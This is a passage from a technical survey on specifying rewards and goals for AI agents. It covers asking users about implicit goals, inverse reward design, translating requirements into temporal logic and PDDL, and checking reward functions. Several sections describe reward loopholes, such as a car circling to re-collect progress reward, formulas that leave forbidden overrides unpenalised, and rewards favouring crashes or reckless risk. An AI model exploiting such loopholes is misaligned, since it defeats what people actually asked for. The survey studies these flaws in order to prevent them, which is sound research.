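while requiring the first term to equal the best achievable return. The second term, with α positive, favours visits to sᵢ. If even the solution to this program never visits sᵢ, no optimal policy does, and the state joins the forbidden list. For the goal list, a similar program looks for an optimal policy that never visits sᵢ. If there is none, sᵢ is a candidate goal.

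The next program uses the robot's transition probabilities to find a policy that comes as close as possible to avoiding every candidate forbidden state and visiting every candidate goal. A variable d measures the violation of each requirement, and the program minimises the sum of these variables. (The printed condition for goals is that visits plus d are at least zero, which is always true, but the text makes clear that the visits should be positive.) If every d is zero, the policy meets the person's expectations whichever candidates are real, so the robot doesn't need to ask anything.

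Otherwise, the robot uses the positive variables to choose what to ask: "Do I need to avoid this state?" or "Do I need to visit that one?" A yes turns the requirement into a fixed constraint and a no removes it. The robot then solves the program again. It stops when it finds a suitable policy, runs out of questions or shows that the fixed constraints cannot all hold.

Suppose someone rewards an office robot for reaching a desk. They believe that the laboratory door is locked and that the only way to the desk is through the hall. In the world they assume, every optimal policy passes through the hall and none enters the laboratory, so the hall becomes a candidate goal and the laboratory a candidate forbidden state. In reality, the hall is closed and the laboratory is open. The robot only needs to ask whether it must visit the hall and whether it must stay out of the laboratory. If the person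 cares about neither, the robot goes through the laboratory. If the laboratory contains an experiment that it mustn't disturb, the robot can report that the task is impossible.

### Results on small grids

The experiments used five kinds of grid world. In Walkway, a movable walkway makes some squares easy to reach, but the person doesn't know about it. In the other four, the person is wrong about obstacles, which doors are usable, where the puddles are, or the paths through a maze. Each kind came in four sizes, with five random versions of each size. The table gives averages for the largest grids.

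| Domain | Grid | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations violated by the comparison method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Fourteen questions is few for a grid of 121 squares but still a lot to ask someone about one errand. Minimax-regret querying, an older method based on questions about side effects, solved none of the problems within the 30 minutes allowed for each.

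The comparison method in the last column is a simplified form of inverse reward design. It gave a positive reward to every candidate goal and a negative one to every candidate forbidden state, then found the best policy without asking any questions. This took less than a second, but the policy usually broke at least one expectation, so the candidate lists are a poor guide without questions. The result is weak evidence about inverse reward design itself, because the simplified version leaves out the central probabilistic inference.

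The paper's own method is guaranteed never to violate an expectation, but only if the robot knows exactly what the person believes. If the robot wrongly assumes the person knows about the open laboratory, it may treat their silence as permission to go in. The definition of a goal is also weak, because it only requires the policy to visit the goal with a frequency above zero, and a policy with a one per cent chance of reaching the desk meets that requirement.

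An extension covers people who expect the agent to behave only roughly optimally. A state is then a candidate if even one sufficiently likely policy avoids or visits it, so the lists of candidates grow and the robot may have to ask more questions. The method doesn't cover plain mistakes in writing the reward, such as bugs in the reward code.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a different way to recover what a designer meant. It assumes that the designer has a true reward in mind but writes an imperfect proxy for it while thinking of a particular training environment. The proxy is then evidence of what behaviour the designer considers good in that environment, but much weaker evidence of what they would want elsewhere.

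A trajectory's features are quantities such as the number of grass cells the robot crosses, and a reward is a weighted sum of them. Let w be a possible set of true weights, and let φ̃ be the average features of the behaviour that the proxy w̃ produces in the training environment M̃. The probability that w is the true set of weights is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the proxy, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. A set of weights therefore becomes more likely if the chosen proxy scores well under those weights compared with the alternatives.

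For example, suppose a lawn has two routes to a target, one over six cells of dirt and the other over two of dirt and two of grass. The proxy sends the robot along the dirt route. One hypothesis is that each dirt cell scores −1 and each grass cell −3, so the dirt route totals −6 and the grass route −8. Another is that every cell scores −1, so the routes total −6 and −4. If the designer could have written a proxy for either route, the hypotheses start out equally likely, and β is 1, then the probability that the designer dislikes grass rises from 0.5 to 0.88.

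Now suppose the training environment contains no lava. Hypotheses that give lava a penalty of 1 or 100 make identical predictions there, so the proxy provides no evidence about which is right. In a new environment, the robot can take a four-cell route with one cell of lava or an eight-cell detour over dirt. A robot that took the proxy literally, with the same penalty for lava as for dirt, would cross the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the trajectory that does best under the worst plausible weights. The total penalty could be 103 on the short route and is 8 on the detour, so the robot takes the detour.

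They tested this on random maps with no lava in training and 5 per cent lava afterwards. Robots using the inference entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. In a harder version, the robot had 50 noisy sensor readings instead of a label for each type of ground. The method still worked well when the designer based the proxy directly on those readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, which misled the robots that took the proxy literally. The inference became harder because the behaviour used as evidence was planned from the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the sensor readings.

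This caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things the designer would have liked. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving the problem.

### Whether there is one true reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan object that inverse reward design looks for a single reward that holds in both the intended and the actual environment, even though Theorem 1 shows that there may not be one. The supervisor with the switches thinks the reward they wrote is already the true one.

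The two-switch example is a weak basis for this objection, because inverse reward design attaches rewards to states. It also defines the training environment as the one where the designer believes the agent will operate, so that environment could contain the supervisor's mistake. In that imagined environment, the proxy takes the agent to the safe state. The formula then assigns higher probability to weights that give the safe state a higher reward, and an agent that plans with those weights in the real world presses B.

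The objection succeeds in other cases. Suppose someone wants a guard robot to spend half its time on each of two floors, and the reward depends only on which floor it is on. They believe the charging dock is upstairs and the robot can either patrol both floors equally or stay by the dock. Patrolling is then better only if time downstairs is rewarded more than time upstairs. If the dock is really downstairs, patrolling is better only if time upstairs is rewarded more, so no reward for being on a floor works in both the imagined building and the real one. A reward for changing floors would work in both, but inference restricted to rewards for states could never find it.

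Mechergui and Sreedharan accept that recovering the person's reward is enough when it leads to the same pattern of state visits in both worlds. Whether a single true reward exists therefore depends on the request, the kind of reward and how the worlds differ. One is more likely to exist if the designer rewards results instead of the steps meant to produce them.

### Subgoals that seemed unavoidable

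People also leave things out of a request because they think those things will happen anyway. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro and expects to walk across the river and through the centre. An agent that plans a metro journey does what the tourist asked, but the tourist may miss sights they were looking forward to.

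Tulli and colleagues look for such omissions among bottleneck states, which every route to the goal passes through. If the river is a bottleneck in the tourist's imagined city, the tourist has no reason to mention it, whether or not they want to see it. The agent tests a state by adding a large penalty for visiting it and a small reward for reaching the goal. If the best policy still has a positive value, the agent can reach the goal without visiting that state, so the state isn't a bottleneck.

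The agent starts with a set of possible human models and collects the bottlenecks from all of them, so it does not need to know exactly what the tourist believes. A finite number of checks is enough even if that set is infinite, because bottlenecks depend only on which transitions are possible and not on their probabilities.

The agent then works out which combinations of candidates it can visit on the way to the goal, and models the choice of questions as a separate MDP. The state records which candidates the user has confirmed or rejected, and each question carries a large penalty. The agent stops asking when it can visit all the remaining candidates in a single plan, or when the user has confirmed a combination it can't achieve.

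Suppose the candidates are the river, the centre and a viewpoint, and the viewpoint is closed. The agent should ask about the viewpoint first. If the tourist insists on it, the task is impossible. If not, the agent can visit the river and the centre without asking about either. If the agent asked about the river first, it would still need to ask about the viewpoint. Tulli and colleagues prove that it is always optimal to start with the candidates that the agent cannot reach under any plan.

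This policy minimises questions, but it can waste the user's time with longer routes. Avoiding a question always takes priority over shortening the route, so if the agent can pass through every candidate, it does so without asking, even if the tourist would gladly have taken the metro. Tulli and colleagues suggest testing whether people would accept more questions in return for better plans.

On 4 × 4 grids, the method reduced the average number of questions to 2.0–3.3, depending on the environment, compared with 3.7–4.8 when the agent asked about every candidate. On 8 × 8 grids, the average fell from 11.6 to 3.2 in three of the four environments, although the agent needed about five minutes of computation to prepare. Each configuration had only three trials, and simulated users answered the questions.

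### Asking before anyone writes the encoding

The methods above need a formal model of the world before they can generate questions. In several papers from 2026, the system asks questions earlier, when it has only a description in words. Much of this work concerns optimisation models rather than MDPs, but the gaps are similar. For example, if a courier company asks for the shortest delivery route without saying whether the courier has to return to the depot, the two readings lead to different problems.

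Ge, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Optimize*, define when a description is ready for modelling. Let c be a plausible way of filling in the gaps in a description P, and let φ(P, c) be the structure of the resulting formal problem. The description is formulation-complete if

|{φ(P, c)}| = 1

that is, if every plausible c gives the same structure. By this standard, the wireless description that A-LAMP used is incomplete, since "overall network performance" allows several objectives.

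The benchmark has 100 descriptions with 178 facts removed. A language model questions a simulated user, who knows the missing facts but reveals only what the model asks about. The best of the four models tested, Claude Opus 4.8, uncovered all the important missing facts in 58 per cent of runs. All four also made unstated assumptions, such as treating a return to the depot as settled without checking.

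Keeping a running list of unresolved gaps helped when the questions came with suggested answers. With the model DeepSeek V4 Pro, it raised the share of fully successful runs from 51 to 68 per cent, but the average number of questions rose from about two to ten. With open questions, 54 per cent of runs were fully successful, compared with 58 per cent for an existing interview method. The main remaining problem was that the model stopped asking questions too early, with important facts still missing in 41 per cent of the open-question runs.

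The definition concerns structure, so it can overlook missing numbers. In an MDP, the best policy can depend on a number, such as the unstated penalty for lost sales in A-LAMP's inventory task. *SAILOR* (2026) asks about missing costs, capacities and penalties within a fixed number of rounds, and judges the recovered values by how much they change the objective value. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026) describes a system that also uses context to correct errors in the description, and asks the user only when the context is not enough.

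Such questions supply missing information, but they don't necessarily correct false beliefs. The simulated users in Ge and colleagues' benchmark answer from a record of the facts, so they are never wrong about the world. A supervisor who has mixed up two switches would confidently give the wrong answer to "Which switch is safe?" They could still answer "Which end state do you want?" correctly, which is a reason to ask about outcomes before methods.

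When specifying a reward function, a longer description does not always replace a conversation. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, asked the language model Gemini 3 to write a reward for giving insulin to diabetes patients. They measured how closely the reward's ranking of trajectories matched that of a hidden true reward, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The reward scored 0.16 with no description of the objectives, 0.27 with a realistic one and 0.21 with an extremely detailed one, although these averages over three runs are imprecise.

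Their alternative begins with a structured conversation between two language models, one playing the stakeholder and the other a facilitator. The models identify what people might care about, check what the agent's observations can measure and write a function for each quantity. The system then sets the weights by comparing imagined outcomes. With the same two descriptions, the method scored 0.85 and 0.84, but on one traffic-control task it did worse than asking for a reward directly. No human stakeholders took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether real people could answer such questions well.

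In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot arm learns from demonstrations how to carry a cup of coffee, and identifies features the demonstrator paid little attention to, such as how close the cup came to a person. It discards what it learned about such a feature, keeps the rest, and asks the user to choose between pairs of movements that differ mainly in that feature. It can also tell the user what it is unsure about. In a study with 12 participants, who each answered ten such questions per task, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved the reward the robot learned, and the explanations also made the questions easier to answer. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of unclear features, so the study did not test whether the robot could identify them itself.

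In simulations where only one feature was unclear, the explanations helped at first but made the reward worse as the questions continued. Users who attend only to the distance from a person don't show how to weigh that distance against keeping the cup upright. One participant had the same difficulty and wasn't sure "how much to prioritize" the highlighted feature over the others.

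## Translating first into logic or a planning language

After someone has asked the right questions, a designer still has to turn the answers into a reward. Some systems first translate the description into a formal language with an exact meaning, then derive a reward or a plan from the result. The formal version is usually much shorter than a simulator, so a person can inspect it. Programs can also check whether a set of formal statements contradicts itself and whether two statements mean the same thing, which no program can do for arbitrary reward code.

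### One sentence and three formulas

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about order in time. A widely used form, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes infinite sequences of steps. Its basic statements, called propositions, are true or false at each step. For example, a can stand for "the robot is at A". Besides the usual symbols for "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), LTL has four main operators:

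- X p: p is true at the next step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- p U q: q is true at some point, and p is true at every step before that.

Suppose someone tells a robot to "go to A and then B without passing C". One translation is

F(a ∧ F b) ∧ G ¬c

The robot must at some point be at A, must be at B then or later, and must never be at C. Another translation is

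F(a ∧ (¬c U b))

This forbids C only between A and B. A third possibility is ¬c U (a ∧ (¬c U b)), which forbids C until the robot has finished the trip. The table shows which routes satisfy each formula, assuming the robot visits none of the three places afterwards.

| Route | Never at C | Not at C between A and B | Not at C until the trip is over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | yes | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | no | yes | no |
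| A, B, C | no | yes | yes |
| A, C, B | no | no | no |
| A, C, A, B | no | yes | no |

The last row shows that under the second formula, a robot that strays into C can go back to A and start again, which few people would foresee.

Two formulas φ and ψ mean the same thing if no sequence of steps satisfies either φ ∧ ¬ψ or ¬φ ∧ ψ. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) runs this test with Spot, which converts a formula into an automaton and checks whether the automaton accepts any sequence. The first two formulas above fail the test because the route C, A, B satisfies one but not the other. A person who cannot read logic can still say whether the robot may take that route.

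Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, check whole sets of requirements for contradictions. When their system finds one, it reports an unsatisfiable core, a small subset of the requirements that already contradicts itself. Suppose a robot must never enter C, must return to its charger again and again, and has its charger in C:

G ¬c,  G F charger,  G(charger → c)

All three requirements belong to the core, because dropping any one of them removes the contradiction. The person may have forgotten where the charger is, or the translator may have written "never" instead of "not during a delivery". The check does not show which mistake occurred, and it cannot detect a mistake that leaves the requirements consistent.

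### A machine that pays the reward

A formula is true or false of a whole sequence, but a learning agent needs a reward at each step. A reward machine can provide one. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward machine as an automaton with a finite number of internal states. At each step, the machine reads which propositions are true, moves to a new state and outputs a reward.

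The second formula, which forbids C only between A and B, needs two working states and a final one. If the three places don't overlap, the machine is:

| Machine state | Robot at A | Robot at B | Robot at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to "A reached", pay 0 | stay, pay 0 | stay, pay 0 |
| A reached | stay, pay 0 | finish, pay 1 | return to "Start", pay 0 |

Anywhere else, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. On the route A, C, A, B, it moves to "A reached", back to "Start", to "A reached" again, and then finishes with a reward of 1. The machine for the third formula differs only in the last column, where C leads from either state to a permanent failure with no reward.

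The machine's state is the memory that this task needs, so adding it to the MDP's state makes the reward Markov. On a grid of 100 squares, this only doubles the number of working states, from 100 to 200.

### How often a well-formed formula is wrong

Quansah and Bonnah's NeuroNL2LTL translates engineering requirements into LTL. A language model first rewrites the requirement in stylised English, such as "always, if p, then eventually, q". A parser then converts this into a formula without introducing errors. The Spot library rejects formulas that are contradictory or true of every sequence, and a repair module tries to fix them.

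On test requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices, 93.7 per cent of the outputs were well-formed LTL, but only 27.8 per cent were equivalent to the reference formula. Spot's checks did not help much, since about 86 per cent of all outputs passed them and only about a third of those were equivalent to the reference.

Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 wrong formulas that had passed. In 41 per cent, the operators had the wrong scope. For example, (p U q) → r and p U (q → r) contain the same symbols in the same order but impose different conditions. In another 28 per cent, one operator had been mistaken for a similar one, most often "until" for "weak until" or the reverse. Encoding "wait until the door opens" with an ordinary "until" requires the door to open eventually, whereas "weak until" also allows the robot to wait forever.

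The system's training has a similar gap. It rewards formulas that parse, pass Spot's checks and need little repair, regardless of what the requirement means. The formula F p would therefore receive the full reward whatever the user had asked for. This training still raised equivalence from 18.2 to 27.8 per cent, presumably because the model had already learned from correct pairs of requirements and formulas.

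A later study, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), reports much better results. Newcomb and Ochoa gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six general language models, five times each, and judged all 450 formulas by hand. The share of correct first attempts ranged from 63 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 83 per cent for GPT-5.2.

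| | NeuroNL2LTL | Newcomb and Ochoa |
|---|---|---|
| Test requirements | about 22,000, some with deeply nested conditions | 15, from easy to very hard |
| Model | 3 billion parameters, specially trained | six general models, given two examples |
| Propositions | supplied with the requirement | chosen by the model |
| Correct if | equivalent to one reference formula | a person accepts it as a translation |
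| Result | 27.8% | 63–83% |

Each difference probably contributes. The general models are newer and stronger than the one inside NeuroNL2LTL. But Quansah and Bonnah tested some older general models on their own requirements, and the best of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached only 15.4 per cent even with five examples. The choice of requirements matters too. Andresel and colleagues found that an open model with 14 billion parameters, without help from their system, correctly translated 68.5 per cent of 70 mostly common requirements.

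Scoring against one reference also counts some reasonable readings as errors. Andresel and colleagues point out that "every request is followed by a grant" could mean a grant in the same step, in the next step or at some later step:

G(r → g),  G(r → X g),  G(r → X F g)

If the third formula is the reference, an automatic test rejects the other two, although a human judge might accept any of the three. The 27.8 per cent figure therefore probably understates how often NeuroNL2LTL produced a defensible translation.

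Letting the model choose the propositions also lets it leave part of the translation undone. Newcomb and Ochoa found that models often packed several conditions into one proposition. In the extreme case, a model could define p as "the robot has gone to A and then B without passing C" and write F p. The formula would be correct, but whoever wrote the code to check whether p is true would still have to interpret the whole sentence.

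Some requirements defeated most of the models. One of them allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and only 17 per cent of first attempts were right. GPT-5 mini wrote

G((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → X p)

Here a means that automatic mode is active, e and h are the special conditions, and p means that the override is permitted. If e is true, the part before the arrow is false, so the formula imposes no condition on p. A system that permitted the override under a special condition would therefore satisfy the formula. G((e ∨ h) → ¬p) could express the missing prohibition. An agent with a reward based on the model's formula would lose no reward by using the override when it was forbidden.

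Longer requirements were not always harder to translate. A requirement to retry a failed connection until one of several things happened had many parts, but the models translated it correctly in every attempt because its wording closely matched the "until" operator. They did worse with permissions and exceptions, which are common in safety rules.

### Sentences with more than one structure

The example with A, B and C is structurally ambiguous because "without passing C" could apply to the whole sentence or only part of it. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the alternative readings instead of choosing one. It translates sentences into signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and measured quantities to the operators above. The system finds up to 40 ways to parse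 a sentence, uses fixed templates to turn each parse into a formula, and merges the formulas that agree.

For "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A", the system returns one formula in which the robot must avoid A only if it chooses C, and another in which it must avoid A whichever place it chooses. The researchers tested 12 sentences, five of them ambiguous, and the system recovered every reading on their list. When asked for every reading, ChatGPT found 11 of the 14 readings of the ambiguous sentences. It missed both readings of a sentence that gave the robot 10 seconds to reach B and then 15 more to reach C "while avoiding A". One of its formulas required the robot to avoid A only from the moment it reached C, so the robot could pass through A on the way.

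The system also scores each reading. For that sentence, it gives 99 per cent to the reading in which the ban covers only the second leg and 1 per cent to the one in which it covers the whole trip. These scores come from a general-purpose parser and reflect grammar. A user with a dangerous area to avoid could easily mean the whole trip, and a system that kept only the top reading would then discard the intended one.

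Full recovery is also measured only against the researchers' list of formulas. Their template for "avoid" always covers a complete time window, so neither formula on the list expresses "avoid A until you get to C". If the robot reaches C after 3 seconds and enters A after 12, it breaks the favoured formula, although many people would say it had finished the job before it entered A.

Words such as "every" and "a" cause a similar problem. Aruta, Improta and colleagues give the example "Every agent can prevent a breach" in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026). The sentence could mean that each agent can prevent some breach, possibly a different one for each, or that there is one breach they can all prevent. They wrote 1,100 sentences about what groups of agents can guarantee, and where both readings are possible, the answer key contains two formulas.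 On held-out sentences, their best small model trained on this material reached 84 per cent accuracy, and the best commercial model reached 86 per cent.

### Planning problems in PDDL

The planning domain definition language (PDDL) describes a world through facts and actions. A PDDL task consists of two files (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024, *Planetarium*). The domain file lists the kinds of fact and the actions, with each action's preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the facts true at the start and the facts that must be true at the end. A program called a planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In its basic form, a PDDL task is a decision process without chance, with a goal in place of a reward.

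A basic PDDL goal concerns only the final state. To express "go to A and then B", the designer has to add a fact such as "has visited A" and make it an effect of moving to A. This fact records progress through the task, as the internal state of the reward machine does.

Different problem files can describe the same task, so Zuo and colleagues developed a test for equivalence. Suppose there are three blocks, and the goal is to have the first on the second and the second on the third. The third block must then be on the table and the robot's hand must be empty, whether or not the file lists these facts. The test adds all such implied facts, represents each problem as a graph of objects and facts, and checks whether the two graphs match apart from the objects' names.

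When Zuo and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2024, 96.1 per cent of the problem files it wrote could be parsed and 94.4 per cent could be solved by a planner, but only 24.8 per cent were equivalent to the correct problem. Not all of the errors were misreadings. The models often gave the objects types, as many published versions of these puzzles do, although the domain file they were given did not use any. Accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this mistake.

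Newer models have almost closed the gap on these puzzles. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) built a system that accepts a problem file only if it parses, fits the domain file, has a valid plan and passes review by a language model. If a file fails, the model that wrote it gets feedback and up to two more attempts. The table gives the final results on about 60 Planetarium problems, with and without a worked example in the prompt.

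| Model | No example: accepted | No example: equivalent | One example: accepted | One example: equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.0% | 26.7% | 58.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 93.2% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without an example, GPT-5.5 still wrote four problem files that passed every check but described a different task. The results also come from favourable conditions, since the puzzles are well known, their descriptions follow templates, and the domain file is correct and given in advance.

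Results are harder to interpret for PDDL 2.1, a version with durations, numerical quantities and something to minimise or maximise. The system accepted 93 to 100 per cent of the files that the two stronger models wrote, but only 7 to 25 per cent matched the reference. No equivalence test was available for these problems, so Rosa and colleagues counted a file as a match only if it had the same objects, facts and quantity to optimise as the reference, ignoring the objects' names. This test can reject files that mean the same as the reference. On the Planetarium problems without an example, it matched only 76.7 per cent of Claude Opus 4.7's files, although all were equivalent to the reference, so the true error rate in PDDL 2.1 is unknown.

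Writing the domain file is harder because the model has to work out the rules of the world. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TEXT2WORLD*, tested this on 101 domains, with descriptions that named each action but not its preconditions and effects. DeepSeek-R1, the best model they tested, wrote a valid domain file 72 per cent of the time. It scored 58 for preconditions and 59 for effects, where 100 means complete agreement with the reference. Up to three rounds of correcting syntax errors raised the share of valid files to 89 per cent, but raised the two scores only to 65 and 67.

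Hu and colleagues checked another model's output by hand and found that most of the errors were missing preconditions or effects. In one of their domains, a robot carries keys through a grid of locked rooms. If the "unlock" action lacks the precondition that the robot is holding a matching key, the file is still valid, and a planner will send the robot through the doors without the keys. A reward for reaching the last room would be correct, but the best policy under these rules would fail in the real world because the robot would not have the keys it needs.

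### Language models as judges of meaning

Validity checks miss many errors, and in one test a language model was also unreliable at judging whether translations were faithful. Hu and colleagues had people and a language model check the same generated domain files for errors of meaning. The model's verdicts were right 55.0 per cent of the time, little better than a coin toss. It flagged only 45 per cent of the faulty files, and when it reported an error, it was right 56 per cent of the time.

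The models in that test are now old, but two studies from 2026 also found unreliable judges. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of their critic's verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful files and rejected 8 of the 17 faithful ones. The sample is small and was chosen to cover different kinds of cases, so these figures don't estimate the critic's overall error rates.

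Aruta and colleagues compared several models' judgments of logical formulas with those of experts. The models that were best at writing formulas were the worst at judging them, because they rejected correct formulas, even their own, that differed in form from the reference. The judgments of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, matched the experts' most often.

Wrong rejections can do damage when a system acts on them. In three planning domains that have no equivalence test, Rosa and colleagues found that repair caused the share of GPT-4.1 mini's files matching the reference to fall from 66.7 to 56.7 per cent. Some of the changed files may still have described the right task, since a file can do so without matching the reference.

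### What the reward can lose

A correct formula can still produce a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. The reward machine above ends the episode as soon as the robot reaches B. This suits the second and third formulas, because nothing that happens afterwards can break them. But the first formula forbids C forever, and a machine that ends the episode at B applies that ban only until the robot gets there, leaving the agent free to enter C afterwards.

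The machine has to keep running to preserve the first formula. It can give a reward of 1 at every step after the robot has visited A and then B, and permanently stop giving rewards if the robot ever enters C. The average reward per step over an infinite run is 1 if the robot satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't, so the policy with the highest expected average is the one most likely to satisfy the formula.

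*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a faithful conversion of this kind exists for every LTL formula, and for the wider class of ω-regular objectives, which covers every property of infinite sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. The designer does not need to know the transition probabilities. The paper also proves that the conversion is impossible in general if the reward has no memory. Suppose B is a dock that the robot cannot leave. Whether the robot goes there directly or through A, it spends all but the first few steps at B, so a memoryless reward gives both routes the same long-run average. A reward machine can limit the reward for time at B to runs in which the robot visited A first.

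The same paper shows that an agent can learn the best policy "in the limit", that is, with unlimited experience. Suppose a robot can patrol either of two corridors forever, and in one of them it has a one-in-a-million chance per step of slipping into C. It is certain to enter C eventually if it patrols that corridor, so only the other corridor satisfies "never at C". Yet in 10,000 steps of practice, the robot has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no difference between them.

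Most learning methods use discounted return instead of a long-run average, and discounting favours speed. Suppose a safe route always completes the trip in 20 steps, while a risky one completes it in 5 steps half the time and otherwise fails. The safe route is better under the formula because it always satisfies it. But with a reward of 1 at the end and γ = 0.9, the safe route has an expected return of 0.14 and the risky one 0.33. The safe route has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.955, and this threshold depends on route lengths and success probabilities that the designer may not know.

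Rewarding each good event and penalizing each bad one can also go wrong. Suppose the request is "keep visiting A, and after some point never enter C again". In every 20 steps, one patrol passes A nine times and C once, while another passes A once and never enters C. With a reward of 1 for A and −1 for C, the first patrol collects 8 every 20 steps and the second collects 1, although only the second does what the person asked. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that such objectives do not depend on how often the agent collects reward. An earlier method took positive and negative rewards directly from an automaton's rules for accepting and rejecting a run. The paper instead uses automata that have no rejecting events and only require certain transitions to occur infinitely often. It then converts satisfying the objective with certainty into reaching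 a target with certainty.

Signal temporal logic produces a number in a different way. Fushimi and colleagues describe its robustness score, which measures the margin by which a trajectory satisfies a formula. For "always avoid C", the score is the smallest margin at any point on the trajectory. If C is a circle with a radius of 1 metre, a route whose closest point is 1.2 metres from the centre scores 0.2, and one whose closest point is 1.8 metres away scores 0.8. Both routes obey the request, but an agent rewarded with this score will take the wider detour. The extra distance may be welcome near a hazard, but the person asked only for the robot to stay out of C.

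All of these conversions also need a function that correctly detects when the robot is at A, B or C. Li and colleagues call this the labelling function, and note that nearly all methods of this kind assume that someone supplies it. Their own system learned to recognise the basic propositions from 350 labelled trajectories of a simulated robot arm, and agents trained on its labels carried out complex tasks, including some that never appeared in the examples. For such an agent, B is wherever the learned function detects B. If the function wrongly labels a doorway as B, the best policy may be to stop in the doorway, even though the formula is correct.

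## Checking a reward against human judgement before training

Even a correct formula can lead to a faulty reward, and a reward written by hand isn't derived from a formula at all. In either case, anyone with the reward function and a description of two trajectories can work out which one scores higher, then ask a person whether they agree that it is better. This can take minutes, whereas training a policy to see what behaviour the reward produces can take days.

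### Eight checks on a reward function

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposed eight checks that need little or no training. A reward that fails any of the first four in the table has a fault, but failing any of the others is only a warning.

| What to check | What a failure reveals | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping mixed into the reward | The reward pays for a method, not an outcome | A penalty for changing lanes discourages moving away from a pedestrian |
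| Preference between two trajectories | The reward contradicts a choice on which people agree | A drive that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked |
| Indifference point | The reward accepts more risk than people would | Driving pays even if one trip in ten ends in a crash |
| Loopholes that agents learn | The reward encourages bad behaviour seen in training | A car circles to collect the same reward for progress again and again |
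| Missing attributes | The reward ignores something people care about | Harsh braking costs nothing |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts one outcome twice | A collision penalty and a repair bill both charge for the same dent |
| Trial-and-error design | The reward may suit only the algorithm used to tune it | The designer adjusts the weights until one particular agent drives well |
| Incomplete problem description | The designer may have overlooked part of the MDP | A paper does not state when an episode ends |

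Only the check for loopholes requires a trained agent. Even then, the designer can confirm a suspected loophole by calculating the return of a trajectory that contains the bad behaviour and comparing it with the return of the same trajectory without that behaviour.

Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, all from 2020 or earlier. Thirteen clearly used reward shaping, and two more arguably did. The shaping rewarded habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane or steering straight. The researchers studied ten papers closely, mostly by writing to their authors. Eight of the ten were among the 13 that clearly used shaping, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the reward that defined the task. A reader therefore could not tell whether a car drove badly because it had learned poorly or because the reward encouraged bad driving.

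Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave a higher return to a drive that crashed halfway to its destination than to staying parked. Knox shows how this happens in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. A car that earns 1 for progress on each of four steps and then −1 for a crash has a return of 3, while a parked car has 0. One of the published rewards gave up to 1 per step for speed and −10 for a collision, so eleven steps at top speed outweighed the penalty for a crash.

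These papers are old, so the review doesn't show how common such faults are today. The comparison applies to any reward, including one written by a language model.

### How much risk a reward accepts

A reward can rank a successful drive above staying parked, and staying parked above crashing, yet still encourage reckless driving. To check for this, the designer finds the chance of a crash at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, called the indifference point.

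Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use an example in which a successful drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If q is the chance of a crash, the two options are equal when

10(1 − q) − 50q = 0

which gives q = 1/6. Under this reward, driving beats staying parked unless more than one trip in six ends in a crash. Few people would get into such a car.

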